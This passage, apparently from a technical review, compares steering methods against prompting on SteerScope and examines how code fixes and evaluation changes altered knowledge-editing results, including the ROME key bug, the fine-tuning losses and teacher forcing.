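The next table gives results for selected methods on the 9B model, again from the 50-concept test. Gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model. Retention is the overall gain in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish divided by the gain in English.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
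| Generated prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
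| SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 | – |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

The fixed prompt had the highest concept gain in this test. It lost half a point of relevance, so it isn't an attractive method, but a user who wants as much of the concept as possible may not need access to activations. A-PSR outperformed only the generated prompt in concept expression.

Some published methods did no better than the random control. Spherical Steering had an overall gain of 0.02 on the 9B model, and AUSteer had a slight loss. Both may work well on the tasks they were designed for, since SteerScope varied only the strength of each method and tested it on one kind of target.

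Methods that learn from the model's outputs generally had better trade-offs than those that only calculate a direction from activations. Yang and colleagues suggest that training gives the learned methods feedback about how the model then behaves, which a difference of averages lacks. This explanation fits the results, but the two groups also differ in how many layers they change and what information they receive.

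At low strengths, some steering methods slightly improved scores on other tests. When Yang and colleagues examined this on MMLU with the 2B model, reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance had helped, the reversed vector should have helped too, so the gains probably depend on how the concept relates to the test. For example, a vector for a scientific topic might make some exam questions easier.

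The methods also rank differently depending on the side-effect metric. Rankings agreed more on the 9B model than on the 2B model, except that refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other metrics. A researcher who measured only knowledge and fluency could therefore choose a method that makes the model refuse too often.

### Does the conclusion depend on the weights?

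Equal weighting is a convention, and few users care equally about mathematics, social bias and fluency, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they counted the generated prompt as undominated if no other method, at any strength, had both higher concept expression and a smaller composite.

| Weights on the eleven metrics | 2B model | 9B model |
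|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Uniform over all possible sets of weights | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result is very stable for users who care about a broad range of side effects. For users who care about only one or two, another method beats the generated prompt in about 1 in 9 cases on the 2B model and 1 in 13 on the 9B model, so they would benefit from checking the individual metrics.

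"Undominated" is a fairly weak property, which even the unsteered model has because it has no side effects. The test shows that switching from the prompt to another method means losing either concept expression or performance elsewhere. Whether A-PSR's extra 0.3 points of concept expression are worth the loss in performance elsewhere depends on the application.

The percentages are also not probabilities that the finding is true, because the reweighting changes only how much each measured score counts. Yang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the individual curves, but these reflect only the choice of concepts. A new training seed, a new set of responses or a different judge could move a curve by more than its interval.

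### How much the methods depend on their training examples

Users of steering may have far fewer than 144 examples, so SteerScope also trains each method on 6, 12, 36 and 72. Sample efficiency is the share of the full overall gain that remains:

$$\text{Efficiency}(n) = 100 \times \frac{\Delta O_n}{\Delta O_{144}}$$

where *ΔOₙ* is the improvement in the overall score with *n* examples. HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share with only a few examples, whereas A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. A high percentage can belong to a weak method, of course, because a vector that does little with 144 examples has little to lose. The steering factor also stays at the value chosen with the full data, which may be too strong or too weak for a vector based on six examples.

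A separate experiment trained each method on five different samples of 24 examples. Its average gains are set beside those from the 144-example English test below:

| Overall gain | 2B, 144 examples | 2B, 24 examples | 9B, 144 examples | 9B, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
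| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| DiffMean | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

A-PSR outperformed the generated prompt on both models when trained on 144 examples, but did worse than it on both when trained on 24. With the smaller set, LoRA also lost most of its effect on the 9B model, and FLAS did so on both models. The training-set size used in a benchmark can therefore determine whether prompting ranks first.

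The two experiments also differ in decoding, since the 144-example test sampled responses at temperature 1 and the 24-example test always took the most probable token. Their concepts and instructions may differ too. Prompting gives a rough measure of how much these differences matter, because it uses none of the training examples. Its score changed by only 0.05 on the 2B model and 0.03 on the 9B model, so the much larger drops elsewhere are probably due mainly to the smaller training sets, although a trained method could be more sensitive than a prompt to the change in decoding.

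Sample sensitivity is the standard deviation of a concept's gain across the five samples of 24, averaged over concepts. On the 2B model, it was 0.12 for A-PSR, 0.10 for LoRA, 0.16 for full fine-tuning and 0.04 for DiffMean. DiffMean's average gain was only 0.03, so for a typical concept the choice of examples could determine whether the vector helped or harmed. The random control's sensitivity was 0.03, which suggests that most of DiffMean's variation is noise.

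Both prompts have a sensitivity of exactly zero because they don't use the examples and the decoding is deterministic. This doesn't show that prompting is insensitive in general. To test that, several language models, or the same one at a higher temperature, could write different prompts for each concept, but SteerScope doesn't include this experiment.

### Steering in other languages

SteerScope trains its interventions once and tests them on translated instructions. The interventions usually still produced the concept in the other languages, but on the 2B model relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods whose effect was large enough to compare, and fluency fell more for 9. With HyperSteer, a typical case, the concept gain was 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72.

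Prompting kept all of its overall gain on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B model. DiffMean kept 46% on the smaller model and 88% on the larger one, so retention on one model is a poor predictor of retention on another. A weak method can also have high retention. A linear probe had the highest retention on the 9B model, 123%, but its gain in English was only 0.21.

### How evenly SteerScope treats the methods

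Yang and colleagues steer both models at layer 20 whenever a method acts at a single layer. This matches the setting for which HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR were developed. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers but 48% of the way through the 9B model's 42, so comparing results between the two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of relative depth.

AxBench offers some evidence about which methods this choice puts at a disadvantage. On the 2B model, DiffMean scored 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 20, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 and 0.51. Prompting, which doesn't depend on the layer, scored slightly higher in the layer 20 test, so the better results at layer 10 are probably not due to easier concepts. SteerScope may therefore underestimate simple vectors on the 2B model. On the 9B model, DiffMean still scored far below prompting at layer 20, the better of the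 two layers in AxBench.

Several of the strongest methods act at more than one layer. A-PSR acts at every layer, and LoReFT and LoRA act at four. The two versions of PSR show how much this could matter. On the 9B model, both used a factor of 2.5, and the overall gain was 1.18 with every layer and 0.93 with layer 20 alone. On the 2B model, the gains were 0.95 and 0.32, although the factors also differed. Comparing A-PSR with DiffMean therefore partly means comparing many layers with one. A-PSR also uses the same generated instruction as the prompting baseline, which gives it information about the concept that DiffMean doesn't get.

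The range of strengths tested may also have been too narrow for some methods. For most vector methods, the largest factor was 5, and the selection rule gave this value for PCA, LAT and the linear probe on the 9B model. A larger factor might work better, so the scores of these three methods could be too low, which would be easy to check by extending the sweep.

The bias from choosing SteerScope's factors on the evaluation data is probably small. The choice uses about 5,000 responses at each strength. With the same standard deviation as in the AxBench example, the standard error is about 0.01, so picking the best of 14 would typically inflate the score by around 0.02. The gap between prompting and DiffMean on the 9B model is much larger, at 0.68, but the bias could change the order of methods that are nearly tied. AxBench avoids the bias but makes a much noisier choice for each concept. A researcher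 could avoid the bias and reduce the noise by choosing one factor for all concepts on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half.

Full fine-tuning is the least comparable entry because it covers only 20 concepts, of which only 13 or 15 were suitable for the language test. Its position between two other methods could easily change with the full set.

These problems affect the ranking of the activation methods more than the main conclusion. A better layer and a wider range might well help DiffMean, PCA and the linear probe, but these methods would have to improve enormously to match the generated prompt. The comparison between A-PSR and the prompt is much closer, and the amount of training data and the choice of side effects can change which one wins.

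### Why EasyEdit2 and SteerScope rank prompting differently

On Gemma 2 9B, EasyEdit2's CAA vector beat a generated prompt by almost 6 percentage points in both tests. SteerScope's nearest equivalent, DiffMean, had less than half of the prompt's concept gain on a model of the same size. The experiments differ in nearly everything else:

| | EasyEdit2 | SteerScope |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Probably pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
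| Target | Less toxic or more positive text | One of 500 specific concepts |
| Test input | Text for the model to continue | Questions and requests |
| Training examples | 2,000 per behaviour | 144 per concept |
| Layer | 24 | 20 |
| Prompt | Generated; wording not in the paper | Generated by DeepSeek-V3.2 from the AxBench template |
| Score | Toxicity and sentiment classifiers | LLM judge |

The model version is an obvious possible explanation. If EasyEdit2 used a pretrained checkpoint, the model had not been trained to follow instructions like the one in the prompt, while CAA could still shift its activations directly. The test inputs may also have contributed. An instruction followed by half a sentence is an unusual document, and even an instruction-tuned model might just continue the sentence.

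The targets could matter too. Positive sentiment is a general quality that can appear in almost any continuation, and a single direction may capture it well. A SteerScope concept can be as narrow as a programming construct. A prompt can name such a concept exactly, but a vector has to be distinctive enough to produce that concept rather than a related one.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that how well prompting works depends heavily on the scenario and the quality of the prompt. This is plausible, particularly for safety, where the prompt has to discourage something instead of asking for it. The paper doesn't print its prompts, however, so readers can't judge their quality.

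CAA also had about 14 times as much training data. DiffMean improved with more data in SteerScope, but SteerScope's results stop at 144 examples, so they don't show how it would perform with 2,000. Differences in scoring can explain only part of the reversal. EasyEdit2 doesn't penalise irrelevant text, which helps steering vectors, but in SteerScope DiffMean was far behind the prompt even on concept expression alone.

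None of these experiments changes one factor while holding the others fixed, so the cause of the disagreement remains unknown. The simplest first step would be to run EasyEdit2's sentiment test on both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with the same training examples, prompt and layer. If the prompt outperformed CAA only on the instruction-tuned model, instruction tuning would explain much of the disagreement. If CAA did better on both, the next step would be to change the test inputs from unfinished text to requests.

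## Where replications and corrected code changed a result

Knowledge editing research has clearer cases than the disagreement between EasyEdit2 and SteerScope. In each, researchers corrected one piece of code, reran the experiment and got a very different result. They corrected an editing formula, a fine-tuning baseline and the code that scored the answers.

### ROME and its two keys

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact by changing one weight matrix. In early 2024, researchers noticed that some single edits destroyed the whole model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports such edits in all three language models it covers. A damaged model may repeat one word whatever the prompt. The damage looked like a basic weakness of the method.

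Two teams independently traced the problem to ROME's published code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli reported this in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), and Yang, Sun and colleagues did so in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), also known as *The Fall of ROME*.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a lookup table. The input to *W* at the position of a subject such as "United States" is the key *k*, and the output *Wk* is the value, which carries information about that subject. To change who is president, ROME searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer with the new name. It then adds this matrix to *W*:

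$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

*C* summarises the keys of many other subjects and helps limit the effect on them. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* makes the fraction cancel and gives exactly *v*\*. The change has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

An edit should also hold when other text comes before the subject. ROME's paper therefore defines the key as an average, *k̄*, over several prompts with random text in front. The code used this average in some places and the key without any added text, *k*₀, in others:

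$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}k_0}$$

The mistake was hard to notice because multiplying this version of the new matrix by *k*₀ still gives *v*\*, so the model passes when a tester asks the edited question directly. The damage comes from the denominator, which should be a kind of squared length and therefore always positive. The code instead uses a product of two different vectors, which can be close to zero and make the update enormous.

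Yang, Sun and colleagues measured this on edits known to cause collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits, compared with 9.60 for normal edits, while the numerator only about doubled. They then repeated the edits using *k̄* throughout. The table gives the highest perplexity after any single edit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

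| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Original code, normal edits | 74.3 | 50.8 | 36.7 |
| Original code, collapse cases | 26,084.7 | 25,909.2 | 10,574.8 |
| Corrected code, collapse cases | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

The correction removed the collapse but didn't explain why the two keys usually agree and sometimes don't. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and its activations in these models differ markedly from those at later positions. Adding text in front moves the subject away from the first position, so *k̄* and *k*₀ end up far apart. Llama 2 avoids this because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every input. When Yang, Sun and colleagues removed the marker, Llama 2 collapsed in these cases too. Llama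 2 also has 21 unexplained collapse cases of its own, out of 21,919 facts in the dataset, all with subjects that end in a full stop.

With the corrected code, edits to the same unusual subjects often fail the standard test, because the code guarantees the new value only for *k̄* and the test uses *k*₀. In the collapse cases, only 5% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 31% of those to GPT-J and 19% of those to Llama 2 worked. When random text was also put in front of the test question, success rose to 100%, 100% and 91%. Fixing the formula made these edits harmless, but they work reliably only if something comes before the subject.

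### What the correction did to ROME's scores

Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J, first separately and then sequentially, with the original code, with r-ROME, which uses *k̄* throughout, and with p-ROME, which uses *k*₀ throughout. The first two scores are the percentage of cases where the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighbouring-facts score measures whether unrelated facts stay unchanged, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all three.

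| 5,000 edits to GPT-J | Edited question | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, original code | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| Separate, r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| Separate, p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| Sequential, original code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| Sequential, r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| Sequential, p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

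With separate edits, the correction added less than three points, and on GPT-2 XL it lowered the overall score slightly, from 89.35 to 89.18. These averages alone would not have revealed the bug, because a few ruined models hardly affect an average over 5,000. In sequential editing, one disastrous edit ruins everything after it, and the same correction added 23 points.

The corrected code, r-ROME, prevented the sudden collapse but didn't fix all of ROME's weaknesses. Its updates still grew as edits accumulated, and the model gradually got worse at other tasks. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the method that their correction doesn't remove.

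EasyEdit almost certainly inherited the inconsistent keys. Gupta opened an issue in its repository, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, asking the maintainers to adopt the new code. They agreed, and his team submitted a pull request, but a conference deadline delayed the work until late May 2024. By 9 June, a user had reported an error with "R-ROME" on EasyEdit's issue list, so the corrected version was probably available by then.

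EasyEdit seems to have added R-ROME beside ROME instead of replacing it, so a user who selected "ROME" could still have run the old formula. In November 2024, EasyEdit's developers also announced that they had fixed computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT. The announcement links to an issue but does not name the bugs, so it is unclear whether they included the inconsistent keys. Papers from this period that report running ROME with EasyEdit could therefore have used any of several different calculations, even within a single year.

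### A fine-tuning baseline with the wrong loss

Papers on editing often include fine-tuning as a baseline, and for years it did badly. One reason was the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. EasyEdit's older baseline, FT-L, follows the code released with ROME. It trains the MLP in one layer and limits how much each weight can change. In March 2024, on a user's advice, EasyEdit added a second version, FT-M.

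Suppose the question is *x* and the new answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*. According to Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, FT-L uses the prediction at a single position to raise the probability of every token in the answer. FT-M trains each token in its proper place:

$$L_{\text{FT-L}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{FT-M}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

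For an answer with three different tokens, FT-L can at best give each a probability of one third immediately after the question. The model learns which tokens belong to the answer but not their order. For a one-token answer the two losses are identical, so a test with very short answers would hide the problem.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes FT-L differently, as training on only the last token of the answer. That would be a different formula with a similar defect, because the model would never be trained to start the answer.

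The results that EasyEdit publishes for Llama 2 7B show how much the loss matters:

| Dataset | Edit success: FT-L | FT-M | ROME | Locality: FT-L | FT-M | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData, recent facts | 55.75 | 100.00 | 97.18 | 43.70 | 64.33 | 54.77 |
| ZsRE | 53.93 | 99.98 | 96.77 | 73.42 | 89.78 | 53.67 |
| WikiBio | 66.33 | 100.00 | 96.08 | 79.86 | 93.38 | 62.74 |
| WikiData, false facts | 45.15 | 100.00 | 98.57 | 50.48 | 76.76 | 51.97 |

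ROME looks far better than fine-tuning at inserting facts when the fine-tuning is done with FT-L, but FT-M beats ROME on both measures in all four datasets. FT-M's new loss did not help on a fifth dataset, which tests edits to a chatbot's sentiment. FT-M scored 46.10 there, FT-L scored 49.50, and both had a locality of zero.

Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the loss. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, first released in February 2024, reports that ordinary fine-tuning with two changes could match or beat specialised editors when making many edits at once. One change was to compute the loss only on the new answer.

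### The order of the updates

FT-M still had a second problem, which appears only with many edits. Editing code typically trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never came back. Yang, Tang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole dataset several times and takes a small step for each example or batch.

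The experiment kept the batch size at one and changed only the pipeline, to isolate the effect of the order. These are the FT-M results after 1,000 ZsRE edits, with the depth-first score before each arrow and the breadth-first score after it. General ability is the average accuracy on five standard tests.

| Model | Edit success | Paraphrases | General ability | Ability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
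| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

To find the cause, Yang, Tang and colleagues divided the 1,000 edits into five groups and tracked each group in Llama 3. After depth-first training, 96% of the edits in the last group still worked but only 51% of those in the first did, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After breadth-first training, between 97% and 99% of the edits in every group worked.

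The change of order didn't improve FT-L, which stayed at or near zero on all three models. Its loss prevented it from learning the answers, so going through them again made no difference. AdaLoRA, however, rose from 3.8% to 90.5% on Llama 3. Someone who tested the new order only on FT-L would have concluded that order doesn't matter.

General ability remained well below its original level, and Mistral's even fell. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates from single examples. Larger batches substantially reduced the damage but made edits slightly less successful on paraphrases. The team also searched for the best part of each model to train, comparing 160 combinations of layer and module in Llama 3. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, the resulting method, LocFT-BF, had a success rate of 98.97%, and the model's general ability was 57.04, almost the same as before editing.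 RLEdit had the next-highest success rate, 66.67%.

That lead comes partly from a difference in tuning. LocFT-BF was tuned by searching over locations, while the other methods kept their official settings except for batch size. The comparison of training orders is stronger evidence, because both versions used the same method and settings.

Breadth-first training also assumes the edits are available together. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that real edits seldom arrive strictly one by one, and that a developer who needs an immediate update can retrain on all the edits so far. They measured 0.27 seconds per edit for the 3,000 edits, or about 14 minutes in total. If the time grows in proportion to the number of edits, retraining after every new edit would take about 14 days in total. Retraining after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours, which seems practical for many uses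 but not for a correction that has to take effect immediately.

### Teacher forcing: scoring with the answer in view

Correct training code can still produce a misleading number if the evaluation is too lenient. Editing papers have commonly scored models with teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the question and checks its first token. It then supplies the correct first token, whatever the model predicted, and checks the second. The score is the share of tokens that match:

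$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_t(x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = y_t\right]$$

where *ŷₜ* is the model's most probable token at position *t*. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each word is one token. A model that begins with "Marie" has already given the wrong answer. But the evaluator replaces "Marie" with "Wilhelm", and a model that knows the name will easily complete it and score two out of three. Teacher forcing also stops the answer at the right length, so the model loses nothing if it would have gone on to say something false.

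In the *Mirage* paper, Yang, Sun and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with a more realistic one. They used EasyEdit to run six editing methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but MEND didn't work with Llama 3. For ROME they used R-ROME, which avoids the problem with ROME's keys. They used two existing datasets and created a third, QAEdit, with 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They tested each model only on the questions it had got wrong before editing. In the realistic version, a short instruction comes before the question, the model generates its own answer until it stops naturally, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer is correct.

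| Average success after one edit | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing evaluation | 95.6% | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Realistic evaluation | 43.8% | 55.7% | 38.9% |

The scores also fell on the two old datasets, so harder questions can't explain most of the gap. The ranking changed too. On ZsRE with Llama 2, the memory-based method WISE scored 99.9% and ROME scored 96.4% under the usual evaluation, but they scored 13.9% and 74.1% under the realistic one.

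To find out which part of the evaluation was responsible, Yang, Sun and colleagues changed the parts separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results fit together as a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Evaluation | FT-M | R-ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
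| Model generates its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Natural stopping point | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Scores for four of the five methods fell most when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Removing teacher forcing lowered their scores by 8 to 25 percentage points. GRACE, which stores edits in a codebook outside the model's weights, lost most of its score when the test prompt differed from the editing prompt.

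These losses depend on the order of the changes. When the test used exactly the same prompt as the edit, removing teacher forcing did not lower FT-M's score and lowered ROME's by less than 2 points, because the models rarely made a first error that could lead to others. Teacher forcing inflates scores most when the model has low confidence in the answer.

The judging prompt in the realistic evaluation counts a correct answer as wrong if the model then repeats it. Repetition is a defect, but it may have a simple cause. Yang, Tang and colleagues point out that earlier editing code left out the end-of-sequence token, which marks where an answer finishes, so the models had no example of stopping. They added the token for every method in their own comparison. Some of the drop in the *Mirage* results may therefore come from the training targets rather than from the editing methods, though no experiment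 in either paper measures how much.

Details like these may explain why nominally the same method gave very different results on Llama 3 8B in two papers. Both the *Mirage* paper and the later one made 1,000 ZsRE edits with FT-M, one at a time, and scored freely generated answers. The success rates on Llama 3 8B were 1.3% in the *Mirage* paper and 75.3% in the later one, compared with 46.5% and 41.1% on Mistral 7B. The later experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 and added the end-of-sequence token, but the papers don't isolate the effect of either change. The papers share several authors and the later one adopted the *Mirage* evaluation framework, so a misreading of the earlier work is unlikely to explain the gap. Under teacher forcing, the Llama 3 model that scored 1.3% on freely generated answers scored 87.9%.

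EasyEdit added the realistic evaluation in March 2025, with help from Wanli Yang, *Mirage*'s first author. It also kept teacher forcing, so "evaluated with EasyEdit" can refer to either score. A researcher comparing new results with a 2024 paper has a reason to run both, because the teacher-forced score allows comparison with earlier work and the realistic score shows whether the edited model can answer a question.

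Sharing a toolkit did not prevent this error, because running all the methods through the same lenient evaluator made them look similarly successful. But the common interface made the error easier to study once someone suspected it, because Yang, Sun and colleagues could change the scoring for every method at once.

### Steering results that vary without a known bug

ROME's code departed from the published formula. In the main replications of CAA, the code appears to follow the method, but the results still vary. Tan and colleagues found the same best layer for Llama 2 as the original CAA work, which is some evidence that their implementation was sound. An average effect can look respectable even when the vector pushes many inputs the wrong way. If steering moves 55% of inputs by 2 units in the intended direction and 45% by 1 unit in the opposite direction, the average is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65.

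In some datasets the effects formed two separate clusters, one of which could be negative. Tan and colleagues found that the format of the question explained part of this pattern. Although the training data had equal numbers of examples with option A and option B as the target answer, the vector often worked better for one letter than for the other. It worked better for B in a dataset that measured corrigibility and for A in one that measured self-awareness. In datasets with Yes and No answers, the models were generally easier to steer towards Yes. Adjusting the model's baseline preference for a letter wouldn't remove the letter bias, because the bias is in how far the vector moves that preference.

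To test whether a vector survives a change of prompt, Tan and colleagues inserted text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either as a system prompt or in the user's message. They compared a vector from the original prompts, *A*, with one made specially for the new prompts, *B*:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

where *s* is the slope of the model's preference for the target answer as the steering factor increases. A value of 1 means that the old vector works as well as a new one would. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts generally stayed easy to steer, but the effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. Vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient, since people want steering mainly for behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

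The same datasets tended to be steerable in both Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which differ in size, architecture and training data, so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are limited evidence for a claim about language models in general. *Steering Off Course* (2025) examines whether steering works across model families.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, asks why some of these datasets are harder to steer than others. He applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of them and found two properties of the training activations that predict success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference for each pair, *dᵢ*, and the final vector:

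$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

One property is how closely the pairs agree in direction. Their average represents them well if they all point in roughly the same direction, but may represent none of them if they point in many. The other property is how clearly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. A researcher can calculate both before generating any text, so they could help identify vectors that are likely to be unreliable with little compute.

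Agreement is also tied to the length of the vector. If every difference has length 1, the length of their average equals the agreement. A dataset with an agreement of 0.2 then produces a vector half as long as one with 0.4, so the same steering factor changes the model's activations half as much. To tell whether a vector steers poorly because it points in the wrong direction or because it is too short, a researcher would first have to scale the vectors to a common length.

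Braun also trained vectors with seven types of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one prompt type tended to be hard with the others. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to an unlucky choice of prompt. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction in the model, so no fixed vector can represent them properly. That fits both predictors, but a correlation across 36 datasets in one model can't rule out other causes, such as training pairs that mix several behaviours under one label.

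Correcting a formula can restore a result, as with the ROME bug, but some datasets would remain hard to steer even with a corrected CAA implementation. A toolkit could help by reporting how much scores vary across inputs and how closely the training pairs agree, alongside the average score.

### Corrections in the repositories

Some corrections never become separate papers. When EasyEdit's developers fixed the ROME and MEMIT bugs in November 2024, they also replaced a table of results in their January 2024 survey of knowledge editing. On the survey's project page, *KnowEdit*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that the corrections and some improvements to AdaLoRA gave better results than before. Anyone who copied baseline scores from the earlier version has numbers that the developers have since replaced, so the version's date matters as well as the title. An earlier entry in EasyEdit's changelog,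 from January 2024, records fixes to the evaluation of MEND that slightly changed its performance.

The README also contains two sets of results that disagree. Both are for Llama 2 7B and a dataset called ZsRE:

| Method | Edit success, first table | Edit success, second table | Locality, first table | Locality, second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 92.45 | 96.77 | 99.63 | 53.67 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 95.37 | 99.49 | 48.32 |
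| MEND | 94.24 | 96.74 | 97.04 | 92.79 |
| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.67 | 100.00 | 30.23 |

ROME disturbs unrelated facts less than MEND in the first table but far more in the second. The most likely reason is that the locality questions differ, since the second table uses KnowEdit, for which the developers reorganised and cleaned existing datasets. Code changes between the two runs may also have contributed, especially to the smaller differences in edit success. A researcher who reran ROME, got a locality of 54 and checked only the first table could easily suspect a bug.

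None of the papers and repositories discussed here measures whether results became easier to reproduce after researchers adopted a toolkit. A study could test this by using the published materials to rerun the main comparisons in editing papers from before and after EasyEdit's release in 2023, then counting how many matched the published results within a stated margin. Counting bug reports wouldn't measure reproducibility, because users will find more of the errors in a popular toolkit than in a repository that nobody else runs.

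## Experiments that change one implementation choice at a time

The replications of CAA found large variation but no bug that explained it. Some of it may come from legitimate implementation choices, such as which token to read or how long to make the vector. A few experiments change one of these choices while keeping the rest of the code the same.

### Where the activations come from

Before computing a steering vector, a researcher must choose which text to run through the model and which token positions to record. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) call this choice activation source selection in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They tested it on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 targets in four families: mentioning something such as coffee, writing in a certain style, refusing to answer, and giving nonsensical answers.

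Ye and colleagues drew vectors for the emoji style from three sources: a prompt containing a question and an instruction to use many emojis, the same prompt followed by an answer full of emojis, and the answer alone. For each source, they recorded activations either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. They built each vector from 16 source prompts and applied it only while the model generated its response. They searched the same layers and strengths for every source and kept the best score. A response succeeded only if a judge found that it showed the target and was still readable, which ruled out repetitive text such as "cat cat cat cat".

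| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source had more than twice the success rate of the worst, even though the worst consists entirely of text that shows the target behaviour. These rates are averaged over models, task families and several ways of computing the vector.

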